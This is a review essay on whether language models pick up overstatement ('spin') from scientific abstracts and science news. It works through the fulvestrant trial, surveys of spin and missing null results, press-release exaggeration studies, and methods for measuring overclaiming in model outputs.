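# Do Language Models Inherit the Spin in Scientific Abstracts and Press Coverage?

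## What spin is and what it would mean for a model to inherit it

Spin is reporting that makes a study's results look more favourable or more certain than they are, whether intentionally or not. Researchers have documented it in journal abstracts, press releases and the news stories that follow. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write from enormous collections of text that include scientific abstracts and science news. A model could therefore learn the overstatement along with the facts, and repeat it to people who ask about a drug or a diet and never see the studies.

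For example, *Double-blind, randomized trial comparing the efficacy and tolerability of fulvestrant versus anastrozole* (Osborne, Pippen and colleagues, 2002) reports a trial of 400 postmenopausal women with advanced breast cancer that had progressed on earlier hormone treatment. The women received either a monthly injection of fulvestrant or a daily dose of anastrozole. The primary outcome, the main measure used to judge a treatment, was the time until the cancer progressed again. The hazard ratio was 0.92, so cancers progressed at a rate about 8 percent lower on fulvestrant. But the confidence interval ran from 0.74 to 1.14, which is consistent with anything from a 26 percent lower rate to a 14 percent higher one. The P value was .43, which means that if the drugs were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide in about 43 of every 100 such trials. This is a null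 result, but Osborne and colleagues concluded that fulvestrant was "at least as effective" as anastrozole and added that the efficacy results slightly favored fulvestrant.

For a 2014 experiment on human readers, Isabelle Boutron and colleagues, who study how researchers report trials, rewrote that abstract without the spin. They hid the drug names in both versions and kept the two close in length. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) prints the versions side by side, and they differ as follows:

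| | Published abstract | Neutral rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Time to progression (hazard ratio 0.92, P = .43) | Treatment A "as effective as" comparator B | Treatment A "not more effective than" comparator B |
| Results in only one version | Clinical benefit rate, 42.2% against 36.1% (P = .26); median duration of response, 19.0 against 10.8 months | Time to treatment failure, 4.6 against 3.3 months (P = .69); deaths, 35.4% against 33.5% |
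| Conclusion | "At least as effective", and an additional treatment option | "Not more effective" |

The main numbers are the same in both columns. The sentence around them is different, and so is which other results are reported.

The warranted strength of a claim is that of the strongest wording the evidence supports, which here would be something like "the trial found no clear difference in time to progression". The published claim goes further. To show that one drug is at least as good as another, investigators normally fix a margin in advance, the amount by which the new drug may do worse and still pass, and the abstract gives none. The claim does have some basis, since the interval makes a rate of progression more than 14 percent higher unlikely. The neutral version goes slightly too far the other way, because "not more effective" treats an advantage that the trial failed to detect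 as one that does not exist. Anyone who wants to measure overstatement needs the warranted wording as the zero point, and a text edited to sound neutral may not supply it.

### The forms that spin takes

Much of the research on spin goes back to a definition that Boutron and colleagues gave in 2010 for trials with null primary outcomes. They defined spin as reporting strategies, "whatever their motive", that present the treatment as beneficial anyway or distract the reader from the null result. *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature* (Chiu, Grundy and Bero, 2017) reviewed later work and found broader definitions that also cover causal claims a study's design cannot support and extrapolation beyond its results.

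Spin has several common forms. Authors whose main outcome was null can stress a secondary one, as the fulvestrant abstract does with duration of response. In *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, de Vries, Roest and colleagues (2018) give the example of a treatment that did no better than placebo but was described as well tolerated, and as effective in patients who had not had earlier therapy. Authors can also describe nonsignificant findings in favourable terms. *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* lists "encouraging" and "trend toward improvement" among the terms used. Some authors use causal wording for correlational data, writing "X increases Y" when they only observed that people with more X also had more Y. Others extend a finding to people they did not study, for instance by recommending a drug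 to all patients after a trial in older women.

Specialists disagree about whether inappropriate extrapolation counts as spin. *Statistical Gems and Cautions From the Statistical Advisory Board* limits spin to distortion within the study itself and treats extrapolation as a separate fault, while *Spin and Methodological Quality of Systematic Reviews and Meta‐Analyses* uses a scheme in which inappropriate extrapolation is one of three kinds of spin. The choice matters for research on language models, because an experiment that counts overgeneralised claims measures spin only under the wide definition. The wide definition fits the present question better, because a reader who wrongly believes that a drug works for everyone has been misled about the evidence.

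Researchers agree more about motive. In politics spin is a deliberate technique, but van Hoesel notes in *A Brief Overview of Spin* that scientists need not be conscious of doing it. *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage* (Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues, 2012) defines spin in press releases as "intentional or unintentional". We can therefore ask whether a model's output contains spin without deciding whether the model has intentions.

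Hedges and generics come up often in tests of models. A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a claim, such as "may" or "suggests". A generic is an unquantified claim about a whole category, such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events", which leaves out how many people benefit, by how much, and compared with what. Dropping a hedge or turning a finding into a generic strengthens a claim without changing any number in it.

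Later papers on fulvestrant kept or strengthened the original claim. Osborne and colleagues wrote that the drug "was" at least as effective as anastrozole. In *Fulvestrant is an effective and well-tolerated endocrine therapy for postmenopausal women*, Vergote and Robertson (2004) pooled that trial with a sister trial, switched to the present tense ("is at least as effective") and concluded that fulvestrant "offers equal efficacy to anastrozole". The pooled data covered more patients, 851 in all, but the interval of 0.82 to 1.10 does not establish equality either. Fifteen years later, the review *Fulvestrant in the treatment of hormone receptor‐positive/human epidermal growth factor receptor 2‐negative* still described the original trial as finding the drug "as effective as anastrozole". Medical text used to train a model would repeat the strong wording many times, often without the interval.

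### Spin and publication bias

Publication bias is the tendency for positive results to be published more often than null ones, whereas spin concerns how authors word the results they publish. De Vries and colleagues discuss two other biases alongside these. Outcome reporting bias occurs when authors publish a study but leave out its unfavourable outcomes or swap its primary and secondary ones. Citation bias is the tendency to cite positive studies more than negative ones. It may matter particularly for language models, because each citation tends to restate the finding and so adds another copy of it to the text models learn from.

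A model could inherit spin without publication bias, or the reverse. If every published abstract were accurate but half the failed trials were never published, a model trained on those abstracts might describe each trial correctly and still greatly overestimate how often new drugs succeed. If every trial were published but the abstracts of failed trials described the new drug as "at least as effective", the model might estimate the number of trials fairly well but misreport their results.

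Most explicit statements of the inheritance claim concern publication bias. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, argues that a model trained mainly on positive results inherits a picture of science in which most experiments succeed. Lee offers no data but proposes giving models only the starting information on several hundred completed clinical trials and testing whether they overrate the chances of those that failed. *A Survey of Scientific Large Language Models* (2025) also names publication bias as a source of skew in scientific training data. Neither argument shows whether models inherit spin in wording, because a model could fail Lee's test and still describe each individual study without exaggeration.

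Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, puts the distortion of the literature into a formula, the "null result gap":

Δ = Pr(the literature presents a hypothesis as successful | it is in the literature) − Pr(the hypothesis is true or replicates | it is in the literature)

If nine in ten published hypotheses look successful and five in ten hold up, Δ is 0.4. Δ shows how large the problem is but not what causes it, because it rises both when an author presents a null result as a success and when a journal publishes chance findings and rejects the null results that would have balanced them.

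### How a model comes by its claims

The first and largest stage of building a language model is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge corpus that includes web pages, books and articles. Pretraining rewards the model for predicting what an author wrote, whether or not it is true. If "as effective as anastrozole" usually comes after "fulvestrant is" in the corpus, the model learns to give that continuation a high probability.

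This stage produces a base model, which has been pretrained but has had no later training. It continues text and does not reliably follow instructions, so a researcher who wants to know what it will state about a drug usually has to write an opening that a factual statement would naturally complete.

Post-training is the training that turns a base model into an assistant. *The Polite Liar* (2025), an essay on why models assert things they do not know, describes the standard method in three steps. Developers first train the model on good example answers. They then have people compare pairs of answers and use these judgments to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answer a person would prefer. Finally, they train the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Automated ratings can replace some of the human ones.

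An assistant answers closed-book when it relies on what it learned in training, without any supplied source text or web search.

### Three questions that need separate answers

The complaint that language models exaggerate science can refer to three problems: spin in a text may mislead a model that reads it, a model may add overstatement of its own when it summarises a text, or a model may overstate from memory because of the text it was trained on.

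Researchers can use the paired abstracts to test whether spin misleads a model. They show the model each version separately, ask how likely treatment A is to benefit patients, and compare the scores, as Yun and colleagues did with 22 models. The difference between the scores measures the model's susceptibility to spin, though some difference would be reasonable because the two versions report different secondary results. Susceptibility also need not come from spin in the training corpus. A model trained only on careful abstracts might be more easily misled by "at least as effective" because its training data contained no misleading uses of the phrase.

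A summary should be judged against its source text. If a model receives the neutral abstract and writes that treatment A works as well as comparator B, the model has added the overstatement itself. The cause could be habits learned in pretraining, an instruction to write for lay readers, or the need to be brief, which tends to remove qualifications. Readers cannot tell which from the summary alone.

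Inherited spin is overstatement in a model's own claims caused by overstatement in its training text. Strictly, then, only overstatement from memory can be inherited. To test for it, a researcher can ask a model, without giving it any sources, how fulvestrant compares with anastrozole after other hormone treatment has failed, and judge the reply against the evidence. If the reply overstates the evidence, the researcher still has to show that overstatement in the training text caused it. The researcher also has to show the cause when testing assistants that search the literature before they answer. For these systems, Chauhan separates bias in retrieving papers from bias in writing the answer and bias in an automated judge's evaluation of it. Chauhan assumed the multipliers for these stages rather than measuring them, but the distinction is sound, because a system can retrieve spun papers and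 repeat them even if its underlying model inherited nothing.

### The rival explanation

Post-training could produce overconfident claims about science on its own. According to *The Polite Liar*, people who compare answers often prefer a confident, slightly wrong one to a hedged, accurate one, so the reward model learns to score confident answers highly and the assistant learns to give them. If this is right, a model would overstate findings even if every abstract in its training corpus were accurate.

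*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a reward model competent at a task should rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, and a direct wrong one last. The rival explanation requires reward models to break this order by penalising doubt even where doubt is right, and the paper describes a bias against expressed uncertainty as common in them. However, the hedge it uses is "I'm not entirely sure", which is about the speaker. Scientific hedges are mostly about the evidence ("in this trial", "the data suggest"), and a reward model could penalise the first kind without penalising the second.

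If models inherit spin, base models should already overstate findings, before any training on rated answers. The overstatement should be worst on topics where the literature is most inflated, and it should exaggerate benefits and play down harms, as the literature does. A model pretrained on a corpus without spin should overstate less after identical post-training. If the overstatement comes instead from rewards for confidence, it should appear or increase sharply during post-training, and it should extend to subjects with no spun literature. Changing the ratings so that they no longer reward confidence should reduce it, even if the corpus stays the same.

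The fulvestrant example shows how to distinguish inherited spin from the effect of rewarding confidence. Spin in the training text makes a model more likely to say that the drug is at least as effective as anastrozole. A reward for confidence makes any flat statement more likely, including "fulvestrant is no better than anastrozole". Both explanations predict missing hedges, so counting hedges measures only expressed certainty, meaning how sure a text sounds, and can't show which explanation is right. The direction of the error is more informative, though not conclusive, since raters may also like good news.

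Spin could also come from both pretraining and post-training. A model may learn both a hedged and an unhedged wording of the same finding in pretraining, and post-training may then teach it to choose the unhedged one. A researcher who compared the model before and after post-training would see overstatement increase and might attribute all of it to the raters, even though the model learned the unhedged wording from a journal.

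## Surveys of abstracts, null results and press coverage

How much overstatement a model could have learned from its training text depends on how much the published record contains. Researchers have examined that record by reading samples of papers for spin, counting how often null results appear, and tracing findings from journals into the news. Most of this research has been on medicine.

### Spin in abstracts

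Many later surveys follow the method of *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results* (Boutron, Dutton and colleagues, 2010). The team screened 616 reports of randomised trials published in December 2006 and selected the 72 that clearly identified a primary outcome and had a nonsignificant result for it. Two readers checked each article against a standard form. They found spin in 18 percent of titles, in the results section of 38 percent of abstracts and in the conclusions of 58 percent. The conclusions of 24 percent of abstracts addressed only the treatment's effectiveness. The sample is small, and the confidence interval around the 58 percent figure runs from 46 to 70 percent.

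Those rates apply to trials with disappointing results. Spin seems to be much less common among trials in general. Chiu and colleagues gathered 35 reports on spin, 31 of which measured its prevalence. Five measurements on null trials gave a median of 60.5 percent of abstracts with spin. Two measurements on superiority trials in general, which test whether one treatment is better than another, gave 16.3 percent.

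A later survey suggests that the two figures are compatible. In *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports*, Khan, Lateef and colleagues (2019) searched six leading journals for 2015 to 2017 and found 229 trials of the right design with a clear primary outcome. Of these, 93 had null results, and 53 of those 93 abstracts (57 percent) contained spin. Even if none of the other 136 abstracts contained spin, the rate across all 229 would be 23 percent, close to the top of the range that Chiu and colleagues give for superiority trials.

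Khan and colleagues also graded how serious the spin was. They found high-level spin in the conclusions of 5 percent of the abstracts, meaning the authors did not acknowledge the null result, expressed no uncertainty and did not call for further trials. Another 32 percent had low-level spin, where the authors typically admitted the null result and then stressed something more favourable. Chiu and colleagues pooled eight earlier surveys that used a similar scale and found high-level spin in the conclusions of 30 percent of 474 abstracts. The prestige of the six cardiovascular journals may explain part of the difference.

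Human readers can check only a limited number of articles for spin. Perlis (2025), in *Characterizing Spin in Psychiatric Clinical Research Literature Using Large Language Models*, used GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones, to screen 663 abstracts. These came from trials and meta-analyses published in the three highest-impact psychiatric journals between 2013 and 2023, regardless of their results. The model flagged possible or probable spin in 296 abstracts, or 45 percent. The odds of a flag fell by about 8 percent with each later year of publication.

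To validate the method, Perlis ran the model four times on each of 60 abstracts from the 2014 experiment by Boutron's group. It flagged every abstract with spin and 9 percent of those without. If the same error rates held in psychiatry, the true share of abstracts with spin would be about 39 percent. But the test abstracts were about cancer, and Boutron's group had rewritten half of them to remove the spin. The rewriting probably made the two kinds easier to tell apart than they are in ordinary abstracts.

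Surveys from 2025 and 2026 report rates of spin from about a third to nearly 100%. *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* and *Spin in the Titles and Abstracts of Allergy and Immunology* report moderate rates. The highest rates are in *Spin reporting is common in pilot and feasibility trials*, which covers hip and knee replacement, and *Ninety‐Seven Percent of Trials Investigating Robotic Interventions in Physiotherapy Contained Abstract Spin* (Tier, Verveer and colleagues, 2026).

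| Survey | Sample | Share with spin |
|---|---|---|
| Boutron and colleagues | 72 null trials, all fields | 58% of abstract conclusions |
| Khan and colleagues | 93 null cardiovascular trials | 57% of abstracts |
| Perlis | 663 psychiatric trials and meta-analyses, any result | 45% of abstracts |
| *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* | 71 myeloma trials | 35% of articles |
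| *Spin in the Titles and Abstracts of Allergy and Immunology* | 66 null trials | 53% of titles or abstracts |
| *Spin reporting is common in pilot and feasibility trials* | 147 pilot trials of joint replacement | 88% of articles |
| Tier and colleagues | 160 trials of robotic physiotherapy, any result | 97% of abstracts |

The 97 percent depends heavily on the checklist. Tier and colleagues counted an abstract as spun if it didn't mention adverse events, and 90 percent of abstracts left them out. Where a trial named no primary outcome, they treated every outcome as primary and counted the abstract as spun if it omitted any. They concede that they may have been too strict. It is more telling that 77 percent of abstracts presented nonsignificant primary results as evidence that the robots worked, usually by citing improvement in the robot group since the start of the trial, even though the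 other group had often improved too.

### Missing null results

*It must be very hard to publish null results* (Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock, 2026) reports the largest count of null findings, which covers political science. The researchers obtained the full text of 101,475 articles published in 156 journals since 2010 and had GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, record whether each abstract reported null results, non-null results or both. On a validation sample, the model missed fewer features than trained graduate students did. Of the 39,820 articles that used statistical inference, 94 percent reported at least one non-null result in the abstract, 18 percent reported at least one null result, and 1.7 percent reported only null results.

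To judge how odd this is, Briggs and colleagues estimated how many null results there should be. Statistical power is the chance that a test detects an effect that is really there, and an earlier estimate puts it at 25 percent on average in political science. They assumed generously that three quarters of the hypotheses are true, and set the false-positive rate at the usual 5 percent. The expected share of null results is then

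1 − (0.75 × 0.25) − (0.25 × 0.05) = 0.80

If a study runs five independent tests, each with an 80 percent chance of a null result, the chance that all five are null is about a third. Yet hardly any published abstracts report only null results. That would require a study with five null results to have only about a 4 percent chance of being published with any of them in its abstract.

If the power estimate is right, researchers' good judgement in choosing safe hypotheses cannot explain the high success rate in political science. Even if every hypothesis were true, 75 percent of tests would still come out null. The result depends much more on the power estimate than on the share of hypotheses that are true, although Briggs and colleagues found strong selection under every plausible combination they tried.

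The count by Briggs and colleagues mixes publication bias with something close to spin. If a study finds one significant result and four null ones but its abstract mentions only the significant one, the article counts as purely non-null even though nothing went unpublished. They estimate that about four in five such studies would have abstracts like this. They say they cannot separate this selective reporting from the failure to publish, and the two would have a similar effect on a model trained on abstracts.

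Psychology offers a more direct comparison, because some of its journals accept Registered Reports. In this format, reviewers assess the question and planned methods before the researchers collect data, and the journal commits to publishing the paper whatever the result. Lee cites a 2021 study in which Scheel, Schijen and Lakens compared 152 standard psychology papers with 71 Registered Reports. They found positive results in 96 percent of the standard papers and 44 percent of the Registered Reports.

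The objection about safe hypotheses is stronger here. Authors may choose the format for ideas they doubt or to repeat contested experiments, and both would lower the positive rate. Some of the 52-point gap could therefore come from the choice of question, but probably not all of it. A study with 80 percent power, a common target, detects a true effect four times in five, so even a field that tested only true hypotheses would have a positive rate well below 96 percent. Preregistration, in which authors publicly file their plans but get no promise of publication, is associated with a much smaller difference. Briggs and colleagues found that 6.3 percent of preregistered articles reported only null results, while 93 percent reported at least one non-null result.

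Much of the filtering happens before an editor sees anything. Lee cites work by Franco and colleagues, who found that researchers never wrote up about two thirds of the null results from experiments funded by the US National Science Foundation. Briggs and colleagues cite a study of confidential journal submissions, which found that the submitted results already showed signs of having been pushed past the significance threshold and that peer review changed the pattern little.

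The methods that authors choose for comparison can also make a field look more successful than it is. Lee cites a 2024 review by McGreivy and Hakim of 82 articles that used machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow. Authors claimed to beat standard numerical methods in 93 percent of the articles, but 79 percent of those claims relied on a weak baseline, meaning that they compared the new method with a slow or poorly chosen version of the old one. McGreivy and Hakim attribute the lack of negative results to researchers almost never publishing them. A model trained on these articles could quote each speed-up correctly and still give a false picture of the field.

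### From the paper to the newspaper

When an abstract contains spin, the main text usually does too. Boutron and colleagues found spin in 58 percent of abstract conclusions and 50 percent of main-text conclusions. Khan and colleagues found it slightly more often in the main text (54 percent) than in the abstract (48 percent).

Press coverage of trials seems to add little spin to what is already in the abstracts. Yavchitz and colleagues compared 70 press releases about randomised trials with the journal abstracts and with 41 news stories. The releases came from EurekAlert!, a distribution service for science news, and dated from December 2009 to March 2010. According to Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press*, the news contained spin that was absent from the abstract in only four cases.

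Sumner and colleagues compared 462 press releases on health research, issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, and the 668 news stories that followed with the original journal articles. For correlational studies, they rated the main claim on a seven-point scale. "Drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" sits low on the scale, "might increase cancer risk" is higher, and "increases cancer risk" is at the top. A release or story counted as exaggerated if it scored above the article. They made the same comparison for advice to readers and for conclusions about humans drawn from research on animals or cells.

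| Type of claim | Press releases exaggerated | News exaggerated when the release was | News exaggerated when the release was not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Causal claims from correlational data | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Claims about humans from non-human research | 36% | 86% | 10% |

These rates and the number of stories in each group imply that roughly 70 to 85 percent of the exaggerated stories followed an exaggerated press release. Journalists working from a careful release seldom added much exaggeration. However, the study measured exaggeration against the journal article, so any overstatement already in the article counted as accurate. Sumner and colleagues say their rates are probably underestimates for this reason.

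The figures do not prove that press releases cause exaggerated news, because press officers and journalists may both tend to exaggerate the same findings. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, tested this with a randomised trial of 312 press releases from nine British press offices. They picked 144 at random, checked whether the claims matched the evidence, and suggested new wording where they did not: "may" or "is associated with" for correlational studies, and direct causal language for experiments. Their measure therefore counts both understatement and exaggeration as errors.

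The effect was small. Headlines matched the evidence in 56 percent of news stories from the intervention group and 52 percent of the others. The main claims in the text matched in 62 and 60 percent, a difference that chance could easily produce. The trial had little power to detect a difference because many of the control releases already used suitable wording and the press offices rejected 24 of the 59 changes that the team proposed. When Adams and colleagues instead grouped the releases by their final wording, the figures for headlines were 60 and 32 percent, but that comparison was not randomised. Careful wording did not reduce coverage, since 55 percent of releases in both groups got into the news.

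Overstatement therefore enters at different points for different kinds of research. In null trials, the authors put it into the paper. In correlational and animal studies, press offices add further overstatement to about a third of releases, in many cases with the authors' involvement or at least their approval. The 2011 rates may be out of date for new releases, but training corpora also include the older coverage. Adams and colleagues found more cautious claims during their trial than in the two years before it, and *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) also reports a decline.

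### Whether the overstatement is systematic

People who argue that models inherit spin often describe the literature as systematically overstated. If so, independent readers should be able to agree on what counts as overstatement, overstatement should appear across fields, and the errors should mostly be in the same direction.

Readers who rate articles for spin agree only moderately. Researchers measure agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they agree perfectly. Khan and colleagues report kappas between 0.64 and 0.79 for the various sections of an article. Tier and colleagues got 0.78 on whether an abstract mentioned adverse events, but only 0.35 on whether it interpreted null results too enthusiastically and 0.28 on whether it recommended a treatment without good reason. Phrases such as "seems promising" caused many of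 the disagreements. The two low kappas are for judging whether claims are too strong, which a test for inherited spin also has to do.

Some schemes classify the same word in opposite ways. Yuan and Tan's *Unravelling the Spin and Selective Reporting in Medical AI Research* examined 423 studies of medical AI from 2023 and reported that 48 percent of the abstracts contained qualifiers, such as "very" and "might", that made findings sound stronger than they were. Sumner and colleagues instead treat "might" as weakening a claim. A single reviewer did most of the coding for the medical AI survey, so its numbers deserve less weight than those from paired raters.

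Rates also vary widely between fields and journals. Chiu and colleagues found rates from 9.7 percent in abstracts of lung cancer trials to 100 percent in the main texts of ten trials of implantable defibrillators. In the allergy and immunology survey, 10 of 12 articles in one journal contained spin, compared with just under half of those in the other two journals. Commercial funding does not explain the pattern. Khan and colleagues found no association between spin and industry money, and *Misleading Reporting (Spin) in Noninferiority Randomized Clinical Trials in Oncology* (Ito, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2021) found misleading reporting in 75 percent of 52 cancer trials, but less of it in those with for-profit funding.

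The surveys are weakest as evidence about the direction of errors, because nearly all of them count only errors that favour the treatment and so leave out abstracts that are too pessimistic. *Are potentially clinically meaningful benefits misinterpreted in cardiovascular randomized trials?* classifies conclusions in both directions. Among 92 trials with nonsignificant primary outcomes, conclusions were neutral in 63 percent, called the treatment superior in 20 percent and called the control superior in 17 percent. The paper also notes that in about a third of these trials, the best estimate of the treatment's effect was large enough to matter to patients, so a flat statement that the treatment did not work would also have been wrong. Khan and colleagues found some spin in 57 percent of a similar group of trials, but they counted even a stray emphasis on a secondary outcome, whereas this paper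 classifies only the overall conclusion.

The word "systematically" fits the missing null results better than it fits spin. Briggs and colleagues found that more than 90 percent of abstracts reported non-null results in every subfield, method and period they examined, and the bias has an obvious direction. Overstatement is common too, especially in reports of null trials, but the surveys measure the share of abstracts with some spin, not how far the wording exceeds the evidence. To estimate what fraction of the exaggeration a model has picked up, researchers would need to measure that excess topic by topic.

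### What reaches a training corpus

Scientific papers make up a small part of a general training corpus. OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, is one of the few whose training data anyone can inspect. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, 2026) reports that the model learned from 2.46 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), of which a little over 2 percent came from scientific articles. That is still about 50 billion tokens. Science news is counted with the general web text, not in this share. The proportion is far higher in the extra training of science-tuned models, which are general models trained further on scientific text or tasks. BioMistral, for instance, is the general model Mistral trained further on articles from PubMed Central, a free archive of full-text biomedical papers.

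Abstracts are free to read almost everywhere, but many full texts are behind paywalls, which van Hoesel gives as a reason clinicians rely on abstracts. A corpus built from public pages will therefore include the abstracts of many trials without their full reports. Authors spin abstracts and full texts about equally often, but the full text also contains the results that contradict the spin. Chiu and colleagues describe a survey of 43 wound-care trials with no stated primary outcome. The main text reported at least one nonsignificant outcome in 32 of these trials, but the abstract did so in only 12. A model trained only on the abstracts could not learn about the null results in the other 20.

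News coverage repeats some findings in several stories. The 312 press releases in the trial by Adams and colleagues led to 2,257 news stories, some of them copies of one another. Developers usually remove exact duplicates from a corpus, but stories that different journalists wrote from the same release remain. In the 2011 sample, each correlational study that made the news led to an average of 2.7 stories, about one of which made a stronger claim than the journal article. A model's training data may therefore include the exaggerated version of such a finding about as often as the abstract, along with one or two stories that did not go beyond the paper.

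Corpora also contain text that counters spin, such as systematic reviews, critical letters, reports of failed replications and the surveys of spin themselves. It is unclear how much these correct it. Reviews also contain spin, and Perlis's model flagged it in 49 percent of meta-analysis abstracts, compared with 43 percent of trial abstracts. The evidence on citations is mixed. Khan and colleagues found that articles with more heavily spun abstracts got slightly fewer citations per year, whereas van Hoesel points to studies suggesting that null results suffer less from citation bias when their authors present them positively. If a corpus contains both a claim and its correction, a model can learn both, and which one it repeats may depend on whether a question is worded more like the opening of a news story or of a critical review.

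## How inherited spin can be measured

Measuring how much published overstatement a model has picked up requires three scores for each claim: how strong a wording the evidence justifies, how strong the wording is in the literature, and how strong it is in the model's closed-book answers. The scores must be on the same scale for the differences between them to be meaningful. Several instruments can score wording, but scoring the evidence is harder because someone has to decide what wording it justifies.

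### Scales of claim strength

Researchers rate claims in press releases on scales that measure how close a claim comes to asserting a cause. A coder assigns a level to the sentence that states a study's main finding. In *Semi-Supervised Exaggeration Detection of Health Science Press Releases*, Wright and Augenstein (2021) converted Sumner and colleagues' seven-point scale into a four-level scale that Li and colleagues had used in 2017. The examples below are invented.

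| Level | Kind of claim | Levels on the seven-point scale | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No relation | 1 | Coffee is not linked to stroke |
| 1 | Correlation | 2 and 3 | Coffee drinkers have fewer strokes |
| 2 | Conditional cause | 4 and 5 | Coffee may prevent strokes |
| 3 | Cause | 6 | Coffee prevents strokes |

The levels are ordered, but nobody has shown that they are evenly spaced. Moving from "may prevent" to "prevents" might mislead readers more than moving from "have fewer" to "may prevent", yet any arithmetic on the levels treats the two steps as equal.

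The scale also misses the spin in the fulvestrant abstract. A coder would probably put both "as effective as" and "not more effective than" at level 0, because both are statements of no difference between the drugs. A researcher studying null trials would need another scale, perhaps one that runs from "does not work" through "no clear difference" and "as effective" to "more effective".

Even a well-chosen scale loses information, because claims differ in more than one way. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) breaks a claim into a hypothesis, a strength, a boundary within which it applies, and a status such as "possible" or "demonstrated", without requiring a single order across all four. For example, "the drug may reduce deaths in adults" is more hesitant than "the drug reduced deaths in women over 60 in this trial" but also broader, so neither is simply the stronger claim.

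Coders can measure breadth separately by marking generics. They check whether a sentence names the people studied, gives a number, or keeps to the past tense. Vergote and Robertson's "is at least as effective" would count as a generic. This coding is simple and works on both abstracts and models' answers. However, some generics are justified, and few people would call "smoking causes lung cancer" overstated. A sentence that isn't a generic can also exaggerate, for example by quoting only the most flattering number. A count of generics therefore measures overstatement only among claims whose evidence does not support a general statement.

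### Detectors trained on abstracts and press releases

Coding by hand is slow, so Wright and Augenstein trained software to do it. They tested it on 663 pairs drawn from abstracts and press releases that Sumner's group and a follow-up study had already scored. The press release exaggerated the abstract's claim in 144 pairs, downplayed it in 113 and matched it in 406.

Wright and Augenstein compared two designs, both built on RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019. In the first, the model received both sentences and chose between "downplays", "same" and "exaggerates". In the second, it rated each sentence separately on the four-level scale, and the difference between the ratings determined the label. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of a detector's flags that are correct with the share of real cases it finds, and is 100 for a perfect detector. The best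 version of the first design scored 47, and the best version of the second scored 61. They note that the second design had an easier task, since two wrong ratings still give the right label if they differ in the right direction.

Most of the errors involved causal claims. The detectors had particular trouble distinguishing a claim that something causes an effect from a claim that it may. This is a serious weakness for research on inherited spin, because a model that drops "may" makes exactly this change. Newer and much larger models would probably do better, but the labels, like those of Sumner and colleagues, would still treat the published claim as accurate. If a researcher replaced the press release with a model's closed-book answer, an answer that called fulvestrant "at least as effective" would pass.

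Researchers also have to match a closed-book answer to a published claim before they can compare the two. Wright (2022), in *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language*, argues that labelling scientific claims true or false misses subtle changes, and proposes first finding texts that discuss the same information and then measuring how it changes between them. Errors in matching carry over into the measurement. Pei and Jurgens (2021), in *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, matched findings in news stories to abstracts by the words they shared. Of the 70 pairs they checked by hand, 63 described the same finding.

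### How certain a sentence sounds

Pei and Jurgens also built a certainty estimator, a language model that scores how sure a sentence sounds on a scale from 1 to 6. They trained and tested it on about 1,550 findings from abstracts and American news stories, each rated by trained annotators. Agreement between annotators was 0.67, on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model's scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.63 on the full test set and 0.57 on a random sample of findings.

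The estimator does better than a count of hedges, which correlated with the ratings at only 0.55 in the annotated data and predicted nothing in the test set. Pei and Jurgens give the example "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship", which expresses strong doubt but contains none of the hedges on their list.

How certain a sentence sounds doesn't show whether its claim is justified, since even a tentative sentence can overstate the evidence. Pei and Jurgens compared 6,586 findings in abstracts with the same findings in the news, and the news versions sounded less certain. Sumner and colleagues found that many news stories exaggerated, and both results can be right. Pei and Jurgens suggest that journalists replace exact figures with words like "roughly", which lowers the certainty score. The same journalist may also present a correlation as causal,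 which makes the claim stronger.

*Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues, 2026) applied the estimator to closed-book paragraphs from 18 models, and every model's average fell between 4.7 and 5.0. Either the models sound much alike or the estimator doesn't detect their differences. The researchers used it because they knew of no dedicated measure of overclaiming, and they acknowledge that it has not been fully validated for that purpose.

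### Language models as judges

Researchers can also give a language model a claim and its evidence and ask it to rate how overstated the claim is. James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) did this in *RIGOURATE* for 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions of 872 machine learning papers. Eight language models picked out the relevant results in each paper and scored each claim from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated), with and without the reviewers' comments. This method compares claims with the paper's own results, so it can detect spin in an abstract but cannot show whether those results fit the wider evidence.

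The scores change with the wording. James and colleagues wrote versions of one claim that differed in strength, while keeping the evidence fixed. A version beginning "our observations suggest" scored 0.1, and one using "formally prove" scored 0.85. On a sample of 30 claims, the automatic scores agreed with those of two human evaluators at 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Another recent test went much worse. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, had a language model label 482 claims from computer science papers, using only a sheet that listed each paper's methods and results. Two doctoral students then labelled 40 of the claims. They agreed with the model on 9 of the 12 claims it had labelled "supported", but on none of the 12 it had labelled "overstated". Liao and colleagues drew no conclusions from the model's labels. The sample is small, but "overstated"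 is the label that matters most for measuring spin.

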